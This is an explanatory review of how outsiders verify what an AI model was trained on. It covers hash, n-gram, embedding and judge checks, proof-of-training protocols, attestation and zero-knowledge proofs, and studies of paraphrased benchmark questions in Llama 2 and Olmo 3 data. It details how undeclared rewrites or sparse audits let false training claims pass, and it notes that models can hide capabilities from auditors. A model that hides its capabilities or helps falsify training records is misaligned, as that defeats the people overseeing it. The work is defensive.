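# Paraphrased, translated and synthetic rewrites of excluded text, and the checks on AI training data

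## How training data is checked, and what a rewrite changes

A large language model learns by predicting the text in its training data, a large collection of web pages, books, code and, increasingly, text written by other models. This collection largely determines what the model knows. Excluding a document from training means keeping it out of the collection, so that the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, never adjust to it. Developers exclude documents to respect copyright or privacy, to keep exam questions unseen, and to prevent a model from learning material that would help someone make a weapon. Excluded text here means any document that a rule or a promise bars from training. A rewrite is a paraphrase, a translation or a newly generated text that carries the content of another text in different words. A promise to exclude a document does not obviously cover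 rewrites of it.

Removing hazardous material before training is one of the most common safeguards for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that developers have sometimes cited this safeguard to justify releasing weights. Scientists outside the companies also want data controls, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed them at the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering.

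Developers who exclude data from training must choose how much the exclusion covers. Maiwald and colleagues, whose models learn from protein sequences, define six nested sets. The narrowest contains only influenza A proteins, and the widest contains all viral proteins and their close homologues (closely related sequences), whether or not those come from a virus. The widest set therefore includes sequences because they resemble viral proteins, while a rule for text that only lists documents has no similar provision for rewrites.

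Several groups may want proof that a developer kept its promise. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point to customers and regulators, who mostly take well-known companies at their word, and to states that build militarily significant AI and may not believe each other's accounts of it. Readers of research papers have a smaller stake, since a new method looks better than it is when the model has trained on the test questions. Liu and Sharma (2026) built the certification system in *Training Witnesses* for these readers. The verifier is the outside party that does the checking, and the declared data is the dataset the developer claims to have trained on.

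### Three questions that sound alike

A verifier can ask whether the declared data are the data the developer used, whether those data contain certain documents, and whether they contain certain knowledge. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) proposes a cryptographic record that lets a verifier confirm that the stated data produced the model. Berghoff, writing at Germany's federal office for information security, warned that the record guarantees nothing about the data's contents, which someone still has to inspect. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a signed training claim should contain today. For data, the list consists of dataset identifiers, versions, digests (hashes) and sampling policies, all of which identify a dataset. A developer can therefore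 declare its data truthfully, with every digest matching, even if the data is full of excluded text.

Searching the declared data for particular documents has the opposite weakness, because the search is useless if the developer trained on different data. A dataset can also contain all the information in those documents without containing the documents themselves.

### The checks, tried on one sentence

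| Check | What it compares | What the verifier needs | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash comparison | Short fingerprints of files or passages | The excluded text or its hash, and hashes of the training data | Which dataset; exact documents |
| N-gram overlap | Runs of n consecutive words or tokens | The excluded text and the training data | Documents, in nearly the same wording |
| Embedding similarity | Vectors meant to capture meaning | Both texts, an embedding model and a threshold | Documents, more loosely worded |
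| Language model as judge | The content of two texts, pair by pair | Both texts, a capable model and a shortlist of pairs | Documents and their content |
| Membership test | The model's behaviour on a text and on unseen texts | The text and the model, usually with its word probabilities | Whether the model saw that text |
| Knowledge test | The model's answers and the right answers | Questions and permission to query the model | What the model knows |

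Suppose the excluded text is one sentence about an invented bridge, "The Arven bridge opened in 1931 and carries trains over the river Sel". The training data instead contain "Trains have crossed the Sel at Arven since the bridge there was opened in 1931". This rewrite keeps the place, the date and the use of the bridge.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, and changing one comma produces an unrelated string. The hashes of the original sentence and its rewrite therefore differ as much as those of two sentences on unrelated subjects. This makes hashes good for establishing whether two texts are identical. Berghoff arranges them in a tree whose single root value stands for the whole dataset, so confirming one item among a million takes only about twenty further hashes. Liu and Sharma record hashes of each batch during training, so a verifier can check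 whether the run used a given sample. If the model trained on the rewrite instead of the original, the check will correctly show that the run never used the original.

N-gram overlap tolerates slightly more rewording. The original is thirteen words long, so it has only one 13-word run, which the rewrite does not contain. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI used shared runs of that length to detect contamination, the presence of a test's questions or answers in the training data of the model that takes the test. The rewrite does share one of the original's eleven three-word runs, "opened in 1931", but a check that flagged text for that match would also flag unrelated texts containing the phrase.

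Ignoring word order reveals a little more overlap. The two sentences share eight of their eighteen distinct words, which gives a Jaccard similarity (shared words divided by all distinct words) of 0.44. But changing only the date in the original, to 1913, produces a false sentence that scores 0.85 against the original and shares eight of its eleven three-word runs. By all these measures, the sentence with the wrong date is much closer to the excluded text than the rewrite that preserves its facts.

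Current checks still rely on this kind of matching. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a scan for matching runs of eight tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The scan extends each match, gives rare runs more weight and removes any document scoring 0.85 or higher. Of the 197,149 matches removed, about 172,000 were near-exact copies, scoring at least 0.95, and the team states that the scan will not find a paraphrased or translated item. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made 46 terabytes of text searchable. They grade a test item by the share of its 50-character strings that occur in that text, calling it clean below 20% and dirty at 80% or above. None of the bridge sentence's four such strings occurs in the rewrite, so the sentence is graded clean.

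A clean grade is less reliable when it has to support a larger conclusion. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) applies the 13-word rule, rescores its models without the matching items, and concludes that contamination does not explain its results. That inference is fair for copied wording. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues the opposite about content, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic versions may remain after exact copies are removed and still point to the answer.

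Embedding similarity is meant to compare content directly. A model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the check measures the angle between two vectors. A verifier must then choose how similar two texts have to be to count as a match. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, explain that a high threshold misses rewrites and a low one flags innocent texts on the same subject. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for semantic duplicates, training items with the same content as a test question in different wording. Even among pairs with a very high similarity, above 0.8, only 60–85% were duplicates. The two bridge sentences and the version with the wrong date would probably all have similar vectors.

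The computing required to embed text does not fully explain why developers prefer to match strings. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 260 gigabytes of text in about two days on eight high-end processors. The K2 Team embedded far more, indexing 994 million documents to find source material for synthetic text, but it relied on n-grams to remove test questions.

A language model can be used as a judge to decide whether two texts have the same content. A large corpus has too many pairs to judge them all, so Yang and colleagues first retrieve the most similar training items by embedding and give the judge only those. Any rewrite that the retrieval misses is therefore never judged. The verdict also depends on how strict the instruction is. The original bridge sentence states that the Sel is a river and the rewrite does not, so the two are equivalent under a loose instruction but not under a strict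 one. Spiesberger and colleagues tested their judge on 190 pairs that they had labelled by hand. It caught at least 96% of the exact or equivalent pairs and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the unrelated ones, but it missed 30.4% of the pairs in which one programming-contest problem was only a subset of the other.

The remaining checks are run on the trained model. A membership test infers from the model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. It typically uses the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the loss on the bridge sentence is clearly lower than on comparable sentences that cannot have been in the training data, the model was probably trained on the bridge sentence. A cruder version gives the model the first half of a text and checks whether it completes the rest. Yang and colleagues note that a model trained on a variation will not complete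 the original, and that a correct completion does not prove the text was in the training data.

A knowledge test checks what a model knows by putting questions to it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-way multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons, to find out what a model still knew after filters had removed related text based on its content. For the bridge, the question would be what year it opened. A model could learn 1931 from either sentence, so the test works regardless of wording, but the verifier can't use it to determine which sentence the developer used. A low score is not conclusive either because, as Choi and colleagues point out, a model's capabilities can be hidden from an auditor who only puts questions to it.

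### Declared and undeclared rewrites

Which of these checks a verifier can use on a rewrite depends on whether the developer handed it over. If so, the rewrite is in the declared data, where the verifier can open it and apply n-grams, embeddings or a judge. In *K2-Horizon*, for example, about three quarters of the tokens that the team kept from one family of public web datasets are synthetic, and the report describes them as rephrasings, translations into English and question-answer pairs that a model generated from web documents. If a provenance record states which source, model and instructions produced each synthetic text, the verifier can also trace a text to its origin without guessing from resemblance. However, the developer may not have marked a declared text as a rewrite, and may not know that it is one.

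If a developer trains on a rewrite without declaring it, no search of the declared data will find it, however well the search recognises meaning. The verifier can then only test the finished model, or test whether the declared data could have produced its weights, for instance by repeating parts of the training between checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Both methods have gaps. Choi and colleagues concede that any procedure that uses much less computation than repeating the whole run will almost certainly miss a false declaration that differs from the truth in only a few data points. Leaving out a handful of rewritten documents would be a difference of that size. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on verifying outsourced training, cautions that behavioural evidence alone does not establish that the provider followed the declared process. Membership tests are also harder here because the verifier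 has the excluded text but not the rewrite, and so has to test the model on the wrong wording.

### Why test questions and invented facts stand in for hazardous text

To measure how much of the original text's content a model learns from a rewrite, a researcher has to know what the model was trained on, which outsiders rarely do with commercial models. Spiesberger and colleagues ran their main experiments on Olmo 3 because its training data are public. Benchmarks also suit this work because each question is a fixed text with a known answer, so a researcher can add rewrites of half the questions to the training data and compare the scores on the two halves. Invented facts give tighter control, because a model that can give the opening date of a bridge that never existed must have learned it from the experiment. Hazardous text offers none of these advantages. O'Brien and colleagues worked only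 with harmless proxies and still chose not to release the data that their filters had removed.

Test questions may be an imperfect stand-in for hazardous knowledge. A question and its answer fit in one short text, so one good rewrite can contain both, whereas knowledge of a technical subject is usually spread across many documents. The K2 Team built a large part of its synthetic data on this observation. For each of about six million questions, it retrieved eight documents and had a model write a new text that drew on them. Such a text may not closely resemble any of its sources, so a check that compares documents in pairs could miss it.

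O'Brien and colleagues lean somewhat the other way. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from only a small subset of the training documents. If so, exclusion would be more promising, but a small subset can still be many documents. Their stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage, though they had deliberately set it to remove too much.

The other difference is that a model can infer some facts from documents that nobody would think to exclude. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further training on only the distances and directions between known cities and places with made-up names such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances included some noise. No document identified City 50337, but the model could answer that it was Paris and name its country. The researchers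 call the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complex facts, and GPT-3.5 is now an old model. Still, the ability makes knowledge tests harder to interpret. A model that can give the year the Arven bridge opened must have been trained on text containing that date, but a correct answer about virology may come from an excluded paper, a rewrite of one, or facts the model combined from textbooks that the rule allowed.

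## A proof-of-training-data protocol faced with a rewritten document

Before a verifier searches a dataset for rewrites, it needs some assurance that the developer trained on that dataset. Choi and colleagues called this problem "proof of training data" and defined a standard for solving it. An honest developer should pass the verifier's tests with high probability. A developer who trained on one dataset and declares another should fail them with high probability, whatever false evidence it can feasibly compute. Their own protocol does not provably meet this standard. They present it as an opening proposal that uses statistical tests that need little compute, backed by the option of repeating small parts of the training. The standard concerns which texts the developer used, regardless of their meaning.

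### How the data determine the starting point

The developer gives the verifier a transcript of the run, which consists of the training data, code, settings and checkpoints. A segment is the set of texts that the model trains on between two consecutive checkpoints.

A dishonest developer might try to work backwards from a finished model, looking for a harmless dataset and a set of initial weights that would appear to lead to it. Earlier protocols left room for this because the developer could choose the initial weights and the order of the data. Choi and colleagues remove that choice by computing the random seed of the run from the data:

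s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training texts, and ∘ joins strings end to end. The developer picks r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed s fixes both the initial weights and the order of the texts. The last texts in that order stay out of training and serve as a validation set of similar text.

Changing one comma in one document changes the seed, which gives an unrelated data order. If a developer swaps a document after training, the new order no longer fits the checkpoints. The verifier can recompute the seed, compare the initial weights, and test whether each checkpoint fits its own segment better than it fits randomly chosen training texts. These checks tie the developer to particular strings, but a dataset that contained a rewrite from the beginning still produces a valid seed.

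### Memorization scores and skipped data

To test whether a checkpoint fits its segment, the protocol relies on a side effect of training. A model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it, and the advantage fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure this with a memorization score for a text d and a checkpoint W:

M(d, W) = mean loss of W on the validation texts − loss of W on d

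Suppose the mean validation loss is 3.20 at one checkpoint and a document's loss is 3.25, so M is −0.05. At the next checkpoint, the validation loss is 3.18 and the document's loss is 2.98, so M is 0.20. The jump of 0.25 suggests that the model trained on the document between the two checkpoints. A single jump could be due to chance, so the verifier looks at many texts from each segment.

The main experiments used the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with 124 million parameters (weights). Choi and colleagues trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the training into 18 segments. They also examined three models from the Pythia suite, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, because their publisher had released the exact order of the training data. On average, a text's score peaked at the checkpoint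 directly after the segment that contained it. The effect was clearer in larger models and weaker towards the end of training, when each step changes the weights less, but in the 1-billion-parameter model it was still visible in the last few checkpoints. The trend with size is encouraging, but it rests on only a few models, all of them tiny by today's standards.

The same jumps give an upper limit on how much declared data the developer skipped. The calculation uses the value below which the lowest 10% of the validation texts' jumps fall. If the developer left out a share κ of a segment, the missing texts should behave like validation texts, so about 10% of their jumps should fall below that value too. The share of the whole segment below the value is then at least about κ × 10%, so dividing the observed share by 10% gives an upper limit on κ. For example, if 2% of a segment's texts fall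 below the value, the developer skipped at most about 20% of the segment.

In the GPT-2 experiments, the ceiling stayed low for honest segments and rose when the researchers left out as little as 5% of the data. The ceiling was too loose to be useful for the smallest Pythia model. A high ceiling does not prove that data is missing, so the verifier treats it as a reason to look more closely.

### Repeating a segment

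To check a segment more closely, the verifier retrains it. The verifier loads the checkpoint from the start of the segment, trains on the declared texts in the declared order, and compares the resulting weights with the next reported checkpoint. Even if the declaration is true, the weights rarely match exactly, because hardware rounds and adds numbers in slightly different ways. The verifier therefore divides the distance between the two sets of weights by the average distance the weights moved during the segment, and accepts the segment if the ratio is below a tolerance.

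Retraining takes more compute than the new statistical tests, which use about 1.3% of the original training compute when the verifier samples 1% of the texts. For each sampled text, the verifier computes the equivalent of four losses, and each loss takes about a third of the computation of a training step (4 × 1% ÷ 3). Retraining one of the 18 GPT-2 segments adds another 5.6%, so the verifier retrains only the segments that look suspicious, for instance because the weights moved unusually far, and a few others chosen at random.

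Checking randomly chosen segments gives limited protection when few are false. Berghoff calculated for a similar scheme that if a developer falsifies five of a run's 2,500 segments and the verifier checks 50, the falsification goes unnoticed about 90% of the time.

Choi and colleagues simulated undeclared data by adding text to a single segment of GPT-2's training, either 50% more from the same source or 5% more from a collection of computer code. The memorization test detected neither addition, because the verifier can only test texts it knows about. The distance between checkpoints spiked at the altered segment, and retraining that segment gave weights clearly outside the normal variation between honest runs.

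### One document in three situations

Suppose the excluded text is a report of about 10,000 tokens on the Arven bridge, and a rewrite keeps all its dates, measurements and names but changes the wording. The developer has promised not to train on the report. The verifier has the full transcript and a copy of the report. The entries below follow from how each test works. Choi and colleagues did not run their protocol on rewrites.

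| Test | Original declared | Rewrite declared | Rewrite used but not declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, initial weights and data order | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Memorization jumps on the declared texts | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ceiling on skipped data | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Retraining a segment | Weights match | Weights match | Mismatch, if the verifier picks the right segment and the addition is large enough |
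| Search of the declared data for the report's wording | Finds it | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| Reading the declared data for content | Finds it | Finds it, if the reader recognises the content | Finds nothing |
| Memorization jump on the excluded report | Expected | Weaker and hard to interpret | Weaker and hard to interpret |

When the developer declares the original, the protocol flags nothing, but a plain search of the declared data shows that the developer broke its promise. The search is worth doing because the protocol gives the verifier grounds to believe that the declared data are the real training data.

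When the developer declares the rewrite, every test of the protocol correctly passes, because the developer has told the truth about its data. Whether it has also kept its promise depends on what the promise covers. Choi and colleagues list two aims for a verifier, which can give different answers here. One is to detect whether a model trained on a particular text, and for the Arven report the correct answer is no. The other is to detect training on data from a disallowed distribution, such as text on writing software exploits. A rewrite of an excluded paper could well belong to such a distribution, but someone has to decide which texts belong to it, and the transcript can't be used to settle that.

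Other researchers have also had difficulty defining what counts as being in the data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls training-set membership an inherently fuzzy concept and argues that definitions should also take in provenance and preprocessing. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) provides experimental evidence of the problem. The researchers used n-gram filters to remove particular sequences from the training data, so the sequences were no longer in the data by the usual n-gram definition. Models trained on the remainder could still complete some of those sequences word for word.

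To check for the undeclared rewrite, a verifier with all the checkpoints can compute the excluded report's memorization score at each one and look for a jump. A jump might well appear if the developer had secretly trained on the original. Training on the rewrite would probably also make the model somewhat better at predicting the original, since the two share names and figures, but other texts about the bridge could have the same effect. The verifier therefore has no obvious way to set a threshold, which is a general difficulty with membership tests on reworded text.

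Retraining is the only one of the protocol's tests that could expose an undeclared rewrite without the verifier having to guess its wording. The verifier trains a model on the data the developer declared and compares its weights with the developer's, without consulting the excluded text. Any additional text changes the weights, whether it is the original, a paraphrase or a translation. A mismatch would show that the training transcript is false but not which text is missing from it, so the verifier would still have to find out whether the developer used a forbidden rewrite or forgot to declare something harmless.

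The Arven report's small size makes it hard for the protocol to detect. One GPT-2 segment contains about 490 million tokens, so the smaller addition in the experiment, 5%, came to about 25 million. The report is about 2,500 times smaller than that. Choi and colleagues therefore say their method cannot yet detect copyright violations, which often involve single works. It could much more realistically detect a rewritten library than a single rewritten paper.

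### What the verifier can read

For a declared rewrite, the remedy is to read the data, in practice with a classifier or another model, since no one can read billions of documents. In published work, even fully open data rarely get this treatment. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the open model OLMo 2, required documents that the model had never seen. To find them, the researchers searched 8.3 tebibytes of declared, released training data for passages of at least 40 words shared with candidate documents. They removed 156 overlapping candidates and noted that heavily paraphrased overlaps might remain.

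A verifier of a commercial model may not be able to read the training data to look for rewrites. The 2023 protocol assumes that the verifier may see the data, weights and code and will keep them secret, but many companies would refuse this access. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead hand over only hashes, and supply the matching data inside a secure computing cluster during the checks. The verifier could recompute the seed from the hashes but could not use them to recognise a rewrite, because nobody can recover a text's subject from its hash.

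Hash matching can miss even the original report. Training code commonly joins documents and cuts the result into pieces of equal length, so the hash of the complete Arven report may match none of the hashes in the transcript. Liu and Sharma deal with this by hashing every window of L consecutive tokens in each batch (L is 32 in their sample code), using a formula that takes little compute to update as the window moves by one token. A verifier can then find a fragment of the report wherever the cuts fall, but still can't detect a rewrite that shares no run of 32 tokens with the report.

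In a secure cluster, the verifier could read the training data as well as hash it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that the developer send its whole transcript to a data centre that both sides trust, where the verifier repeats parts of the run. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes rooms cut off from outside networks, in which the verifier checks random samples of records the developer committed to in advance. Both designs are meant for states that distrust each other. If the agreement allows the verifier only to compare hashes and rerun training steps, a declared rewrite will pass there too.

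### Replaying training since 2023

Much of the later work keeps the basic plan of recording a training run and repeating sampled parts of it. Its main contributions are more precise comparisons and lower overhead.

One weak point is the tolerance for hardware noise, which can hide a small addition. *OVIG* compares gradients, the corrections that training computes at each step, and bases its tolerance on measured differences between honest runs. Liu and Sharma go further and replay single updates using a sealed copy of the compiled training program. For every update, their system records fingerprints of the data, the weights before and after, and the optimizer's internal state. After the developer has committed to that record, the system chooses at random whether to replay the update, so the developer cannot know in advance which updates it will check.

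With 1% of updates replayed, training a model of 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long. In tests on a model with 100 million parameters, the system caught added data almost every time once there was as much of it as earlier research had found poisoned data needs to alter a model's behaviour. Liu and Sharma report that the 2023 method could not reliably detect such additions, but the comparison covers only its statistical test. Choi and colleagues had themselves said that this test cannot detect added data and that retraining is needed to find it.

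The gain for a single document is smaller than these figures suggest. A text that affects one update has about a 1% chance of coinciding with a replay, while one that affects 300 updates has about a 95% chance. The system also depends on a protected program running on the developer's machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour.

*SciCheck* (2026) adapts the plan to scientific research, where no outside party has a financial reason to check anybody's work. The scientist commits to the checkpoints from each epoch (one pass through the data) with a single hash and stores only the segments later drawn for checking. Every submission first goes through a statistical screen that needs no checkpoints. The paper notes that such care is necessary because researchers showed they could construct records that passed the original proof-of-learning check, the forerunner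 of the 2023 protocol, with less computation than honest training would take.

The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights according to the scores its answers receive. Choi and colleagues exclude it because the model writes the data during training, so the data cannot be hashed or used to compute the seed before training starts. This exclusion matters more now than in 2023, because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning.

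### Certificates from hardware and from mathematics

A verifier can rely on a processor's signed statement about the training instead of repeating the work. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) runs training inside a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor, linked to an Nvidia H100 chip that can prove its own configuration. The software hashes each record together with its position in the dataset when the training code reads it, then multiplies the hashes. The order of multiplication does not affect the result, so the final value identifies the dataset even when the code reads it in random order. The processor then signs a statement linking this value to the settings and the finished model.

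Chantasantitam and colleagues demonstrated this for GPT-2 training and reported an overhead below 11% for common operations. Preparing a dataset that stayed on disk took about 60% longer. They assume the chips can be trusted and exclude physical attacks on them from their threat model.

The signed statement identifies the data by hash, so it covers a rewrite that the code read from disk just as it covers any other data. The system can also certify preprocessing by signing hashes of a dataset before and after a given program alters it. If that program were a content filter, a developer could presumably prove that it had run the filter on all its data, but the proof would not show how many rewrites the filter recognised.

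Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. They let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines the version for training as a proof that a model was trained correctly on a committed dataset, with no further information about the model or the data. A dataset is committed when the developer has fixed a binding fingerprint for it. A verifier who receives only this proof cannot inspect the data any more than one who holds only hashes, but has much stronger assurance that the computation was correct.

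Some proofs certify less than the whole training run. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes one in which the auditor chooses some inputs and the developer proves that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on them. The work required does not grow with the number of training steps. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the auditor learns one value computed from the hidden weights and nothing about the training data. If the auditor may choose the evaluation text, such a proof could support a test of what the model knows, though, as usual with such tests, the source of that knowledge would remain uncertain.

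Proofs that cover every training step are still too slow for the largest models. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that this can change. In their design, the developer publishes one hash covering the model's architecture, initial weights and dataset before training starts, then fingerprints intermediate results during the run. Devices under the auditor's control record the traffic between machines, so the auditor has evidence that doesn't come from the developer. The auditor then challenges randomly chosen steps.

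They project that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, and that a working prototype is about three years away. They say nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, the half of training that computes corrections to the model, for a full language model in the arithmetic that the chips actually use. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning.

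### Certifying a claim about content

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) warns that verifying training means little without credible claims about the data, and ties its proofs to records of the data's provenance and to a stated policy. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include a more direct claim, in which a developer could commit to keeping the share of its dataset that a public classifier flags below some limit. To check this, the proof system would run the classifier on a random sample of the dataset without showing the texts to the auditor, then use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate the share in the whole dataset. This would certify the dataset's content, and could in principle cover rewrites if the classifier recognises them.

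Sampling limits what the developer could promise. With about 15,000 randomly chosen documents, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the flagged share of the whole dataset is at most one percentage point higher than the sample's. In a dataset of a billion documents, one percentage point is ten million documents. If the classifier flags nothing in the sample, a sharper calculation lowers the upper bound to about 200,000. That might be good enough for a rule that limits how much virology a model is trained on. To promise that one particular report was excluded, the developer would have to run the classifier on every document and prove that it had done so, and the result would still depend on the classifier's accuracy.

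## Reworded test questions in the training data of Llama 2 and Olmo 3

Most of the evidence on whether software can recognise rewrites comes from research on benchmarks. That research also shows how much a model gains from training on a rewrite, because the gain appears in its benchmark score.

### What Llama 2 learned from rewrites

In 2023, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2, a family of open-weight models from Meta, on reworded versions of two popular tests, MMLU and GSM-8K, and then gave the models the original questions. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and GSM-8K has school mathematics problems. They repeated the experiment with CodeLlama, the Llama 2 models for programming, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short coding tasks.

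| Model | Test | Score before | After training on rewrites | After training on the test itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 45.3 | 88.5 | 100 |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.8 | 89.9 | 100 |
| Llama 2 7B | GSM-8K | 14.6 | 86.7 | 100 |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM-8K | 28.7 | 95.3 | 100 |
| CodeLlama 7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 67.7 | 100 |
| CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 | 100 |

The models tested on MMLU were trained on the rewrites 16 times over. Their scores in the table come from rewrites that changed only the question, not the answer options. When the options were reworded too, the models scored 82.0 and 85.9, still far above their scores before this training. On HumanEval, the larger CodeLlama scored higher than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which scored 67.0.

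Yang and colleagues rewrote every question in each test, leaving none for comparison, so some of the rise may come from practice with the style of the test. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, separated the two effects by training on only half of a benchmark and comparing the scores on the two halves. After repeated training on original GSM-8K questions, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 79 points higher on those questions than on the half it had not seen. With rewrites, the difference was 50 points. In a more realistic run, with one pass through the questions and ordinary training data mixed in, the difference was 51 points for originals and 21 for rewrites. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, showed smaller differences in both settings, and rewrites had a little over half the effect of the originals. The rewrites therefore taught the models about the particular questions,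 though less than the originals did.

### Retrieval followed by a judge

N-gram overlap detected none of the rewrites in the 2023 experiment. Yang and colleagues used only rewrites that shared no long run of text with the original, so we cannot infer from this result how often the method misses ordinary paraphrases.

Their own detector retrieves training items with an embedding search, then uses GPT-4 to judge them. For a dataset called CodeAlpaca, the search retrieved only the closest item for each question. With that setting, checking HumanEval takes 164 judgements, however large the training data.

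They tested the detector on 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs, using F1, which combines the share of flagged pairs that are real matches with the share of real matches that it flags. A perfect detector scores 1. The detector scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on reworded MMLU questions in abstract algebra, sociology and US history. A plain embedding threshold did slightly better in the first two subjects, at 0.985, but fell to 0.805 in US history, where a different embedding model scored only 0.11.

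No single threshold works for every subject, because questions resemble each other more in some subjects than in others. A cut-off of 0.8 works for algebra but misses reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 flags many unrelated algebra questions. The judge's main advantage is that it doesn't need a cut-off. However, this test was easier than checking a real corpus, because half of the pairs were real matches and the rest were random pairs, which are easy to reject. In a real corpus, nearly all candidates are texts on the same subject that aren't rewordings of the test question.

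Yang and colleagues then searched public training sets. In a 4-gigabyte sample of The Stack, a collection of computer code, they found rewrites of 31 HumanEval tasks, or 18.9% of the test. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, contained rewrites of 21 tasks. One of these was to add up the numbers from 1 to n. Any beginner's course might include that exercise, so the OpenAI model may well have produced it without drawing on HumanEval. The detector can show that two texts have the same content, but not that one derives from the other. This limitation matters if a developer promised to exclude a document and everything made from it, but much less if the developer promised to exclude the content itself.

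### Searching the training data of Olmo 3

Three years later, Spiesberger and colleagues used the same combination of retrieval and judge on a much larger scale. They embedded a 1% random sample of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and all of the smaller datasets later used to turn it into an assistant. They searched this material for duplicates of problems from four benchmarks, which were MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (programming contest problems), MuSR (murder mysteries) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles in which clues determine things like who lives where and who owns what).

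For each programming problem, they took the training texts in the top 0.1% by similarity and had a Gemini model judge up to 100 of them from each dataset. A stronger Gemini model reviewed the pairs the first had flagged. They found at least one semantic duplicate for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem.

These percentages are based on a broad definition, in which a training text counts as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem. Of the CodeForces pairs, 63% shared an algorithm but described different problems, 8% had a training problem that was more general than the test problem, 10% were paraphrases in the same language, and 15% were nearly word for word. In a sample of the MBPP pairs, the corresponding figures were 43%, 23%, 19% and 2%. Most of the duplicates are therefore not paraphrases or translations, and the percentages would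 be lower if only those were counted.

Spiesberger and colleagues regard both figures as lower bounds, because they searched so little of the pretraining data and the judge missed many pairs in which the training problem included the test problem. But the judge also made errors that could raise the MBPP figure. When they checked it against their own labels, it counted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs as duplicates. At that rate, 100 unrelated candidates per problem would produce four or five false duplicates on average, enough to give nearly every problem at least one. The 100% figure therefore depends on how many false duplicates the second model removed. It probably isn't far off, because the closest matches alone included a duplicate for about 90% of the MBPP problems. The CodeForces figure is less likely to be inflated this way, because the judge flagged none of the CodeForces validation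 pairs that were unrelated or shared only a technique.

The duplicates were rare in the corpus, although most test problems had one. Only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, so checking only the closest match would have missed most of the affected problems.

### How much standard decontamination removes

The Olmo team had already removed test questions from its data by n-gram matching. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced this and several other procedures that developers have published, and counted how many of their confirmed duplicate pairs each would have removed.

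| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared string of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared 13-gram (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8, with 13-gram matching | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Software for finding copied code | Not run | 0.21% |
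| Embeddings made for code, similarity of at least 0.8 | Not run | 0.20% |
| All methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

String comparison can't be expected to match two contest problems that tell different stories and share only an algorithm, but the methods also missed closer matches. Near-verbatim restatements and paraphrases make up a quarter of the CodeForces pairs, more than twice the share of pairs that all the methods together removed.

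The Olmo team's decontamination procedure also missed exact copies. At least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test was in the reinforcement learning data word for word, an error the team has since corrected. Publishing a decontamination method therefore does not guarantee that it worked on every dataset.

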